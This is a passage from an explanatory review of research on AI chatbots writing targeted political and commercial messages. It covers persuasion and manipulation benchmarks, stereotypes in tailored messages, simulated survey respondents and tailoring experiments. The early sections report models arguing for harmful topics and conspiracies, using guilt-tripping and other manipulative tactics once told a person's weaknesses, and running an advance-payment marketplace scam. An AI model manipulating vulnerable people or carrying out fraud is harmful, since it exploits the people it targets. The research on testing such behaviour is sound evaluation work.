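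Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended on its settings. It tried to persuade on about 90% of harmful topics when set to a low level of reasoning, and on about 25% when set to a high level. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one about a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered the rate to 75%. These rates are from early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since then.

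Begmuratov (2026) independently repeated part of the test in a five-week training project. When given 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, four open-weight models argued for 85% to 100% of them, which agrees with the original findings on conspiracies.

### Exploiting a person's weaknesses

A message with a harmless purpose can still take unfair advantage of its recipient. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* with a benchmark called PersuSafety, which has 472 tasks with unethical aims, such as financial scams and spreading misinformation, and 100 with ethically neutral aims. In each task, one model tries to persuade another in a conversation of up to 15 turns. People checked whether the persuader had refused the task. If it had not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversation from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on each of 15 unethical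 tactics.

Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most unethical tasks and Mistral 7B accepted most of them. Yet Claude used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues infer that a model's willingness to refuse does not predict how it behaves once it accepts a task. That may be right, but each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted. Claude's score therefore comes from a smaller and different set than Mistral's, and the two might have behaved more alike on the same tasks. Claude also judged its own conversations, although human checkers found the judge's assessments 92.6% accurate overall.

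The result most relevant to targeting comes from the neutral tasks, in which nobody asked the models to manipulate. Liu and colleagues ran these tasks once without telling the persuader about the other party's weaknesses and once with a description of them, for example that the person was anxious or prone to guilt. With the description, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Llama 3.1 8B's score for emotional appeals more than doubled, from 0.47 to 1.07.

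A business could get the same effect by accident. A shop that pastes in notes about a nervous customer and asks for a friendly sales message might receive a more manipulative one than it wanted. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the experiment used simulated people, live conversation and models from 2024, and most customer records do not describe a person's emotional weaknesses so explicitly.

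Other testers have asked models to commit fraud. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), one model plays an online marketplace seller who takes advance payment for goods that will never arrive, and another plays the buyer. Giving the seller model an ordinary description of the scam, like those consumer-protection agencies publish, was enough to get models to run it.

Responses to fraud requests are easy to score because a model should refuse them. The supplement seller's truthful but worrying message is harder to score, because a tester would first have to decide what the right response is.

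### What a sound test needs

Testing reliably whether a chatbot will write fundraising texts aimed at mothers requires sending the request many times, because chatbots generate text partly at random and the same prompt can produce an answer or a refusal. If a chatbot agrees half the time, two attempts will give different results half the time, and the tester might mistake the difference for a change of policy. Even 20 agreements in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chatbot that refuses about one request in seven.

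The tester should also repeat the test and record the date each time. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) is a good model. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the team queried 12 models nearly every day from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 prompts, and published the over 16 million responses it collected. The prompts asked about the election rather than requesting campaign material. But repeating the Post's request daily and recording the responses would have shown whether ChatGPT stopped writing texts to mothers in August 2026, and on which day.

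While Kowal and colleagues were designing their test, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it offered to developers and retired the earlier one. Nobody can now check the first results by rerunning the test, so dated records are the only evidence left.

Each forbidden request should be paired with legitimate requests that are as similar as possible, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. For the fundraising texts aimed at mothers, the tester could ask for a fundraising text to all supporters and a text inviting mothers to a school open evening. If the chatbot writes only the invitation, it is avoiding political campaigns. If it writes only the fundraising text, it is avoiding messages for particular groups, and a clinic that wants to remind mothers about children's vaccinations will have trouble too. *InfoOps Bench* similarly included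 two control experiments to distinguish models that recognise a harmful claim from models that avoid all political posts.

Test results can also vary a lot with how the tester reaches the model. Most people use an app, such as ChatGPT, in which the company has added its own instructions and tools. Developers can instead connect their software to the underlying model through an API (application programming interface) and write the instructions themselves. In 2024, when journalists reported that Llama 2 had answered election questions poorly, Meta objected that this was a model for developers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports Meta's claim that its public app, Meta AI, mostly answered the same prompts by directing users to official sources.

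Meta's objection is fair when judging what voters see, but weaker when judging what campaigns can obtain, since a consultant can build a tool on the developer version. The Attempt to Persuade Eval tested the commercial models through developer access, with an instruction to persuade already in place, so its results are better evidence of what a developer could build than of what a person using the app would get. A test of campaign requests should try both the app and developer access and report the results separately.

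### Saved memory

Testing the ChatGPT app is also difficult because two people can type the same question and get different answers based on what they have told it before. Its memory feature draws on earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to keep.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to reproduce this with new accounts. They gave ChatGPT a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often to the user with Republican opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more often to the user with Democratic ones. The study is small and relies largely on the researchers' reading of the answers, but it showed that a user's history is hard to fake. Typing the opinions ten times left nothing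 in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT first saved an opinion only after a conversation of eight prompts about abortion.

Researchers at Princeton University avoided the problem by using real people's accounts. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterms. A browser extension used each person's account to ask about the Senate candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being given the memory setting.

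The repeats were essential because ChatGPT's answers vary even with memory off. Two answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations more, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, when one had memory on than when both had it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. These effects are small, the analysis is preliminary, and the differences seem to come from what an answer emphasises. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice.

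The audit asked voters' questions and did not request campaign material, so it does not show whether memory also affects refusals. Memory could plausibly make refusals more or less likely. A campaign worker who has discussed a candidate with ChatGPT for months has given it much better material for a text to mothers than the Post's one-line prompt did, but also more reason to recognise the request as campaigning. Even with memory off, the account is not anonymous, since the model can often still see the user's full name and approximate location. Tests from new accounts or through an API cannot show how memory affects refusals. That would require repeating the Post's request from campaign workers' accounts, with memory on and off, and comparing how often ChatGPT agreed.

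## Stereotypes in the targeted messages and advice

When a chatbot writes a message for women, or for people over 65, it has to guess what those readers care about. Unless the user supplies survey or customer data, it can only rely on associations from its training, some of which are stereotypes. The same associations affect its advice about which groups to approach. Mistakes in the advice are harder to notice, because bad advice can be as well written as good advice.

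### Climate messages for men and women

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) examines 50-word messages that three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1) wrote to men and women in four age groups. Each message supported either clean energy or oil, gas and coal, which Islam calls the "pro-energy" position. In the first round, the prompts gave only the position and the reader's sex and age group, and each model wrote 16 messages. In the second round, the prompts added one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health, and each model wrote 440 messages.

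A single message can give a false impression of stereotyping. GPT-4o greeted one group of men as "Midwestern Innovators" and told young women "your voice can drive change", which looks like a stereotype of men as doers, but it also told the women to "be a leader in the green revolution". Islam's study therefore counted words in the messages and compared the counts using an odds ratio.

In Islam's example, "driven" makes up 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of the 600 in messages to women. The odds of "driven" are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other adjectives. Islam adds 1 to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero when a word never appears. The odds are then 26/476 (0.055) for men and 11/591 (0.019) for women. Dividing the men's odds by the women's gives about 2.93, although Islam reports 2.47. A word is more typical of messages to men if this ratio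 is above 1 and of messages to women if it is below 1.

The first round had too few messages to compare single words, so Islam grouped words into categories. These are the main odds ratios:

| Category | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (e.g. "ambitious", "daring") | 4.03 | 1.44 | 4.20 |
| Personal (home and family) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Masculine | 2.01 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
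| Professional | 1.15 | 0.43 | 3.58 |
| Leadership | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Ability (e.g. "smart", "expert") | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| Feminine | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Communal (e.g. "kind", "caring") | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.12 |

All three models used more agentic words for men and more home and family words for women. The other categories were less consistent. GPT-4o, for example, used ability words more often for women. With only eight messages per sex, a few words can change the ratios a lot. If each set contained 20 words from the lists, three agentic words for men and none for women would give a ratio of 4.7.

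The second round is better evidence because it has 220 messages per sex for each model. GPT-4o's most typical nouns for men included "trailblazer", "adventure" and "patriot", and its most typical for women included "comfort", "tradition" and "home". Llama's list for men is mostly terms of address, such as "gentleman", "dude" and "bro", and its list for women includes "lady", "girl" and "sister". These terms are weak evidence of stereotyping, since the prompt specified the reader's sex. They also affect the category scores, because Islam's masculine category includes "guy" and "dude".

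Islam also ran a word-association test, which checks whether the words typical of messages for each sex are closer in meaning to words about career and power or to words about family and support. All the scores leaned in the stereotyped direction. The two highest were for nouns in the messages from Llama (0.18) and Mistral (0.22), where the men's lists included "man" and "brother" and the women's included "woman" and "sister". Those words have such associations in ordinary English, so the test partly measures the language and not the messages.

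Differences in tone varied by model. Llama wrote more formally to women, but the other two models showed no significant difference. An emotion classifier gave Llama's messages about future generations an average "caring" score of 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. GPT-4o's messages on climate policy scored higher on approval for men (0.46 against 0.37) and on optimism for women (0.28 against 0.19). Islam made 168 comparisons (28 emotion categories across two themes and three models), of which 25 passed the usual 5% threshold, compared with about eight expected by chance. There is probably a real pattern, but some of the individual differences are likely to be due to chance, and some are tiny.

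### The Persuasion Bias Index

To measure how forcefully a message is worded, Islam created the Persuasion Bias Index, which adds three scores:

- **Agency** is the number of high-agency verbs (which present someone as in control) minus the number of low-agency verbs, divided by the total of both.
- **Certainty** is the number of certain words, such as "will" and "must", minus the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could", divided by the total of both.
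- **Imperatives** is 0.1 times the number of commands.

For example, a message might have three high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb, two words expressing certainty and two hedges, and two commands. Its agency score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and its certainty score is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. The commands add 0.2, so the index is 0.7.

These are the second-round averages, with women's messages first and men's second. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

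| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.42 / 0.60* | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Certainty | −0.19 / −0.06* | −0.32 / −0.18* | −0.26 / −0.14* |
| Commands per message | 2.35 / 2.20 | 2.17 / 2.10 | 2.30 / 2.10* |
| Index | 0.33 / 0.56* | −0.01 / 0.12* | 0.17 / 0.23 |

All three models used more certain wording for men. The other components show no general pattern of more forceful wording for men, and Mistral gave women significantly more commands.

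The certainty gap is also smaller than it may sound. A message scores 1 if its only relevant word is "will" and −1 if its only relevant word is "can", so replacing a lone "can" with a lone "will" in six or seven of every hundred messages would produce a gap of this size. Islam also counts "can" as a hedge, although it often isn't one in campaign writing. Mistral's message to women in the Southeast received the lowest possible certainty score, even though it used "can" in a rallying cry, "Together, we can power our homes and careers".

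The agency score has problems too. Islam could calculate it for 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages, 241 of Mistral's and only 70 of Llama's, because the rest contained no verbs from the list. In the published examples, the words highlighted as the basis for the scores include the nouns "waves", "storms" and "trips" (in "fishing trips"), so the program seems to have mistaken some nouns for verbs.

The index counts features of wording and does not measure whether anyone is persuaded, so the results don't show that men received more persuasive messages. A message full of commands might irritate a reader, and a hedge such as "could" might make a claim more believable.

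### Messages for different ages

Islam's summary describes messages to younger people as more assertive, but the index doesn't support this:

| Age group | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Large 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 25–44 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 45–64 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 65 and over | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o and Llama wrote most assertively to people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral to those over 65. No model wrote most assertively to the youngest group.

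The first-round results on warmth are also doubtful. Islam reports that words such as "kind" and "caring" were most typical of messages to seniors, but in the published figures they peak at ages 45 to 64 in all three models. The figures are also above 1 for every age group, which is impossible if each is an odds ratio comparing one group with the other three, because a word cannot be more common in every group than in the rest.

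Two findings about age seem more reliable. All three models wrote less formally to people aged 18 to 24 than to any older group, and their vocabulary also varied predictably with the recipient's age. GPT-4o's typical words for seniors included "stewardship", "safety" and "grandchild", while "innovation", "leader" and "career" were among the words it used least for them.

Islam also concludes that adding a region and a theme amplifies the differences between groups. The audit did not test this for assertive wording, because Islam never applied the index to the first-round messages. The two rounds measured vocabulary differently, so those results are hard to compare.

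### Stereotype or real difference

People over 65 are more likely than younger people to have grandchildren, so mentioning grandchildren to them isn't necessarily stereotyping. A difference between messages to two groups may reflect a stereotype, a real difference in taste, or a real difference that the model has exaggerated. Islam's audit can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't test the messages on any men or women.

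Human advertisers also write differently for different groups. Islam and Goldwasser (2024), in *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs*, had language models guess the intended audience of real climate advertisements. The models were right 88.55% of the time overall, and 94.92% for advertisements aimed at women. Chatbots may therefore be partly copying advertisers. But advertisers have stereotypes too, so their habits are weak evidence of what readers want.

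An experiment could settle the question. Researchers would take pairs of messages on the same policy, theme and region, one written for women and one for men, and randomly assign men and women to read either version. If each sex responded better to its own version, the difference in wording would match a real difference in taste. If both sexes responded equally well to both, the model would have changed the wording for nothing. And if women responded better to the men's version, the model would have been giving them a worse message. The researchers should also ask whether readers felt patronised, since a message can persuade some people while annoying others. (Whether tailoring persuades better than one good message for everyone is a separate question.)

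To find out whether a model exaggerates a real difference, researchers also need to know how large that difference is. Large surveys measure this for opinions.

### How well models represent groups

A campaign that can't afford a poll can ask a chatbot to answer the poll questions in the role of different voters. Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, got 56,000 answers from GPT-3.5 for about $18. The answers tracked differences between liberals and conservatives well, with correlations typically above 0.85, but were much worse on differences by age, race and gender. GPT-3.5 also relied too heavily on the usual left–right divide when answering about the war in Ukraine, which began after its training data ended. The same problem could occur with a local library tax, since a model's training data may not cover the dispute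 and its answers may follow national party lines instead.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models against a US survey of social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. They calculated how much of the variation in people's answers a trait explains. For political views, this could range from none, if liberals and conservatives gave the same mix of answers, to all, if everyone's answer depended entirely on their politics.

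Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but they explained up to about 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the models' answers. The models' answers greatly exaggerated a real political division over gender roles and showed one over banks that barely exists.

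Chen and colleagues also examined how this would affect a campaign choosing a segment to target. They compared the segment most in favour of something among real people with the segment most in favour in the model's answers. For Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between segments was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. It picked the wrong segment in 50% of US comparisons and 72% of international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, it showed a large division where real people barely differed. For example, real people with more and less schooling were less than 5 points apart in their support for government responsibility for people's welfare, whereas the model's answers showed a gap of 74 points.

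Some of this may be noise, because the models answered for only about 100 people per question and small groups differ by chance, whereas the human figures come from the full surveys. But with 100 people in seven political categories, politics would appear to explain only about 6% of the variation by chance, so chance can't explain the 67% found on banks. The wrong-segment rates are less alarming than they look, because choosing the wrong segment matters little when the real segments are almost the same.

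Newer models still exaggerate partisan differences. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans were 2.2 times as far apart as real ones, and opinions within each party had only 41% of the real spread. It answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, which may have made its answers too consistent, but the other two models answered one question at a time and erred in the same direction.

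Models can also portray demographic groups as more alike than they are. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that on half of the questions tested, the models' answers favored the same side whatever demographic profile they were given. The paper attributes this partly to training that aligns models with widely accepted moral values, which makes it hard for them to represent people who disagree.

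An average can hide these errors. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared the views of simulated homeowners and renters in an experiment about affordable housing. Qwen nearly matched the difference between owners and renters among Democrats (−0.18, against −0.19 for real people), but greatly understated it among Republicans (−0.04 against −0.34) and overstated it among independents (−0.50 against −0.33). The last two errors partly cancelled out, so Qwen looked more accurate overall than it would be for a campaign trying to reach Republican renters.

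The library survey found that support for funding depended on attitudes, not age. A chatbot that exaggerates the differences between groups might still tell the library volunteers that retired people oppose taxes and that they should concentrate on parents, which could lead them to ignore retired people altogether. If the chatbot also makes each group too uniform, the volunteers will not hear about the retired people who would gladly vote yes.

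Testing messages on simulated readers has a similar problem, because the simulation can exaggerate the messages' effects. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which news stories presented government spending in different ways. The stories had moved real people's views by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but moved those of Qwen's simulated people by 0.64. Qwen predicted fairly well which stories had more effect, but a campaign that relied on its effect sizes would expect far too much from a change of wording. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point that simulated answers can look realistic without showing how a message would affect real people.

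### Race, religion, class and country

Islam's audit covered only sex and age. Studies of other traits mostly examine how models describe or judge people, rather than the messages models write to them. But the same associations could easily affect targeted messages.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models describe themselves as members of various groups. Descriptions of Black people emphasized resilience, those of Middle Eastern people religion, and those of nonbinary people gender identity. If a chatbot did the same when writing for the library campaign, a letter to Middle Eastern families might focus on faith when they wanted to know about the homework room.

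The evidence on race is mixed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested whether 19 models judged text differently according to the name attached to it. Eighteen rated people with Black-sounding names as less self-disciplined, and the difference was significant in seven. Eighteen also rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, but this was significant in only one. These effects are small, but they could still matter if a campaign had a chatbot sort thousands of letters from supporters, because errors in the same direction would add up.

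By contrast, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found that GPT-4o-mini predicted opinion about equally well for white and non-white people, and for men and women, but did worse for conservatives. They divided race into only two categories, so they could have missed errors about particular minorities.

Chatbots may also favour some groups when choosing pictures. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) changed only the race or gender of the person shown in advertisements and asked models which version was more persuasive. The models that could see the images consistently preferred those with White people, often because they seemed more elegant. A business that followed this advice would use fewer pictures of people of other races, without evidence that its customers wanted that.

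*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) found that predictions of Americans' survey answers were less accurate for people with low incomes. A version of the analysis using combinations of traits also suggested lower accuracy for non-white women. A charity offering help with heating bills might therefore get worse advice about the people it most wants to reach.

Stereotypes also differ between models. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers moved sharply to the economic right when it was told to answer as a white person, while Llama 4's answers on economics did not move for any ethnicity. Several models' answers moved right for an American and left for a Canadian. If two chatbots give conflicting answers about what a group thinks, at least one is wrong, so asking a second chatbot is an easy way to catch some mistakes. Matching answers are weaker evidence that both are right,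 because both chatbots may have learned the same stereotype.

Advice about other countries may be worse than advice about the United States. On US questions, the best model in Chen and colleagues' study only matched a lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On international questions, every model was between 11 and 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

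### Insult, missing information and bad advice

Stereotyped targeting can insult readers. Llama told older women in the Midwest to "shine like the heartland sun", and Mistral ended a message to young women with the hashtag "CleanEnergyQueen". Some readers would find these phrases charming and others condescending. The insult is worse when the message reduces someone to a trait they didn't expect the sender to know or care about.

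Readers can also miss out on information. If the library volunteers tell parents only about the homework room and retired people only about the reading group, a retired teacher who would love to help with homework may never hear about the homework room. She cannot notice the omission, because she sees only her own letter. If both letters leave out the cost of the tax, neither group can make an informed choice.

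Islam's audit does not measure this harm, because a warmly worded message can still contain all the facts. But in one severe example from the audit, Llama seems to have mistaken "pro-energy" for personal vitality, and promised women over 65 in the Northeast "mobility and reduced fatigue". It made similar mistakes in messages to men, so this probably isn't sexism, but a woman who received that message would learn nothing about the oil and gas policy it was supposed to promote.

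An audit of missing information would list the important facts and count how often each group receives them. *Towards Equitable AI* (2025) took a step toward this for financial marketing. It defined groups by traits such as income, education and marital status, generated about 100 slogans for each group, and sorted the slogans' key words into categories, including one for the product's benefits and features.

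Bad advice mainly harms the user, who may spend money on the wrong segment or write separate messages for groups that hardly differ. It can also harm people the campaign ignores as a result. For example, a clinic that wrongly concludes young men don't care about vaccination may stop inviting them.

These harms can occur separately. An insulting message might still contain all the facts. Checking for offensive words would miss a polite message that leaves out the most important facts, or an excellent letter from a campaign that followed terrible advice about whom to approach.

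### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot how opinions are distributed within a group, instead of asking it to play one member at a time. Gong and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions for 20 groups. Asking for the distribution was more accurate in 77% of cases. When the model played individuals, it often gave the same answer all 20 times.

Asking a model for the spread of opinions doesn't necessarily correct exaggerated differences between groups. When Chen and colleagues did this, the overall results became much more realistic, but Sonnet 4.6 still exaggerated how much people's traits predict their opinions. A campaign could therefore estimate total support for the library well but misjudge who supports it. Using a larger model did not reliably help.

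Another approach is to tell the model to avoid stereotypes, or to give each simulated person a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these remedies often made the group look more varied by making its members' answers more random. Over ten days, 8.1% of real people's answers moved to the other side of the scale. With Qwen and these remedies, between 14.9% and 18.1% of the simulated people's answers switched sides when they were asked twice.

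Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values, and particular issues on which they differed from their party. Qwen's simulated people then switched sides 7.4% of the time, close to the human rate, and their opinions on different issues were related more realistically. The method worked less well with GPT-6.1-Sol. For that model, a plain instruction to vary the answers worked better when combined with corrections based on real party-level survey totals. A campaign that turns to a chatbot because it lacks survey data won't have the totals needed for these corrections.

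Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, had GPT-4o work out each simulated voter's ideology before predicting their vote. This step, together with information about the candidates, cut the average error in predicted state results for the 2020 US election from 22.8 percentage points to 5.2. The changes reduced the model's political bias but did not remove it, and GPT-4o still exaggerated voting differences by gender, race and education. Targeting depends on those differences, so correct state totals are not enough.

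*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that making a model better at predicting individuals could make it worse at reproducing the spread of opinion in the group. A campaign therefore has to decide which kind of accuracy it needs before it can tell whether a remedy has worked.

Small changes in how a prompt identifies people also affect stereotyping. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that indicating ethnicity through a surname, instead of naming the group, showed promise in reducing stereotypes. But names can trigger stereotypes too, as the test of Black and Hispanic names on 19 models found.

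These remedies were all for simulated people and may not work for targeted messages. A sensible precaution for messages is to describe the reader's concern rather than their demographic group. The volunteers could ask for a letter to people who would like more company instead of one to "retired people". This gives the chatbot less reason to mention grandchildren, but the volunteers would still need to find out who wants company.

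They can also test for stereotypes by changing only the group named in the request, for example from mothers to fathers. Any difference in the facts between the two letters should have a reason. A chatbot's answers vary even when the request stays the same, so they should compare several letters of each kind. They could also give the chatbot a list of facts that every version must include, such as the opening hours and the cost of the tax, and check that each letter has them. They could then show the drafts to a few parents and retired people, who can judge better than a chatbot whether a letter is patronising.

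## Experiments on whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

A fair test of tailoring compares a tailored message with a good message written for everyone. Many experiments instead compare it with a message written for a different kind of person, such as a letter about grandchildren sent to a student. The mismatched message may do worse than one with no tailoring at all, so a tailored message can beat it without being any better than a general one. With a few exceptions, experiments that include a general message have found that tailoring adds little or nothing.

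### The conflicting results of 2024

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran the largest of the early tests, with 8,587 people in the United States. They asked each person for ten facts, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words in favour of a position on one of four issues. Some people read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their real traits, and others read one tailored to traits they did not have. A third group read a message that GPT-4 had written without knowing anything about them, and a control group read nothing. These are the increases in support over the control group, in percentage points:

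| Issue | Untailored | Tailored | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average the tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, but chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.226). The untailored message was significantly better on China and NATO. Messages tailored to nine traits did about as well as those tailored to one. Hackenburg and Margetts call the untailored version the "best message", but they did not choose it by testing it against alternatives. GPT-4 wrote it to persuade "a person", and a campaign that tested several general messages first might have found a stronger one.

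Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reached the opposite conclusion. This is the Bristol research mentioned earlier, in which ChatGPT rewrote a vaccine advertisement for people high or low in openness. In two studies, 440 and 804 people in the UK rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. In two more studies, each with about 800 people, participants rated versions rewritten by GPT-3 or ChatGPT. People generally found an advertisement more persuasive when it suited their level of openness. The effect was small, and smaller for the AI versions. On the paper's measure, it was 0.07 and 0.08 for the original advertisements, 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's. The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

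In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) also reported gains from tailoring. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, they used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to advertise iPhones, trainers and exercise, and to argue for action on climate change. They matched the messages to traits such as extraversion or to moral values such as loyalty and fairness. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

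Only the last of these experiments included a general advertisement. It involved 297 people whose personalities the researchers had already measured. The tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people who saw it first said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike trainers, the gains were 0.17 points and about $5, too small to distinguish from chance. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip gives a writer more to personalise. The instructions may also explain some of the difference. ChatGPT received the name of the trait for Rome but a description of it for the trainers, so some people saw an advertisement written for "a person who is disorganized and careless".

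### Explaining the disagreement

Whether tailoring appears to work depends a good deal on what the tailored message is compared with. In the Bristol experiments with AI-written advertisements, everyone saw a version aimed at either high or low openness, and nobody saw a neutral rewrite. Six of the seven experiments by Matz and colleagues likewise compared messages written for different kinds of people. In the NATO experiment, the tailored message was 4.7 points more persuasive than the wrongly tailored one but 2.8 points less persuasive than the untailored one, so tailoring would have appeared to work if the untailored message had been left out.

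The outcomes also differed. Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's support for a policy, while the other two teams relied mainly on ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which are easier to shift. When Matz and colleagues showed 320 people just one advertisement or speech on each topic, those who saw a matching one rated it as more effective but were not clearly willing to spend or donate more. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes and intentions, but that means ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes.

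People can notice that a message suits them without being more persuaded by it. In the GPT-4 experiment, readers of tailored messages were 4.3 points more likely than readers of general ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves, but the tailored messages did not change opinions more than the general ones did.

The choice of traits may matter too. A chatbot told only that someone is a 50-year-old Catholic electrician has to guess what that person cares about, and chatbots often guess badly about groups. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest this as one explanation for their result. Another is that the strongest argument for a policy is usually the same for everybody. Personality may be a better guide to the style of message someone likes, but a campaign would have to infer it, whereas age and party are often in the voter file. None of the three studies tested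 both kinds of trait on the same messages, so they can't show how much the choice of traits contributed.

After Teeny and Matz criticised the null result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that it did not prove AI tailoring ineffective, since they had tested one model with one style of prompt. They also cited the experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues described earlier as evidence that targeting can help on some issues. In that experiment, a statistical model matched messages to people using data on how people had responded. A chatbot asked to write for a Catholic electrician has no such data, which may be why it does worse.

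### Debating an opponent who knows your traits

A chatbot has more chances to use personal information in a conversation than in a single static message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people in the US with either another person or GPT-4 for a short written debate, and assigned the sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

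The most widely quoted results compare AI with people. When GPT-4 knew the participant's traits, the odds that the participant came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponent 64.4% of the time. These figures combine the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary debater.

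The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with and without the traits. Its odds of persuading its opponent were 81.2% higher than a human's with the traits and 21.9% higher without them, though the 21.9% could have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so knowing the traits raised the odds by roughly 49%. This is a large effect, but the evidence for it is fairly weak (P = 0.04), because each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

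It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the information. Its writing style looked much the same with and without the traits, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different issues to raise. The debate format makes the result harder to interpret, because participants in every other condition tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Tailoring may therefore have worked partly by counteracting the effect of arguing a case, an effect that someone reading a leaflet doesn't experience.

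*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial US political issues. The studies compared a generic AI-written message with customised messages and with interactive ones designed to make people think harder about the issue. Neither type was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

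In a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured more precisely how much tailoring helps and compared it with other ways to make a chatbot persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

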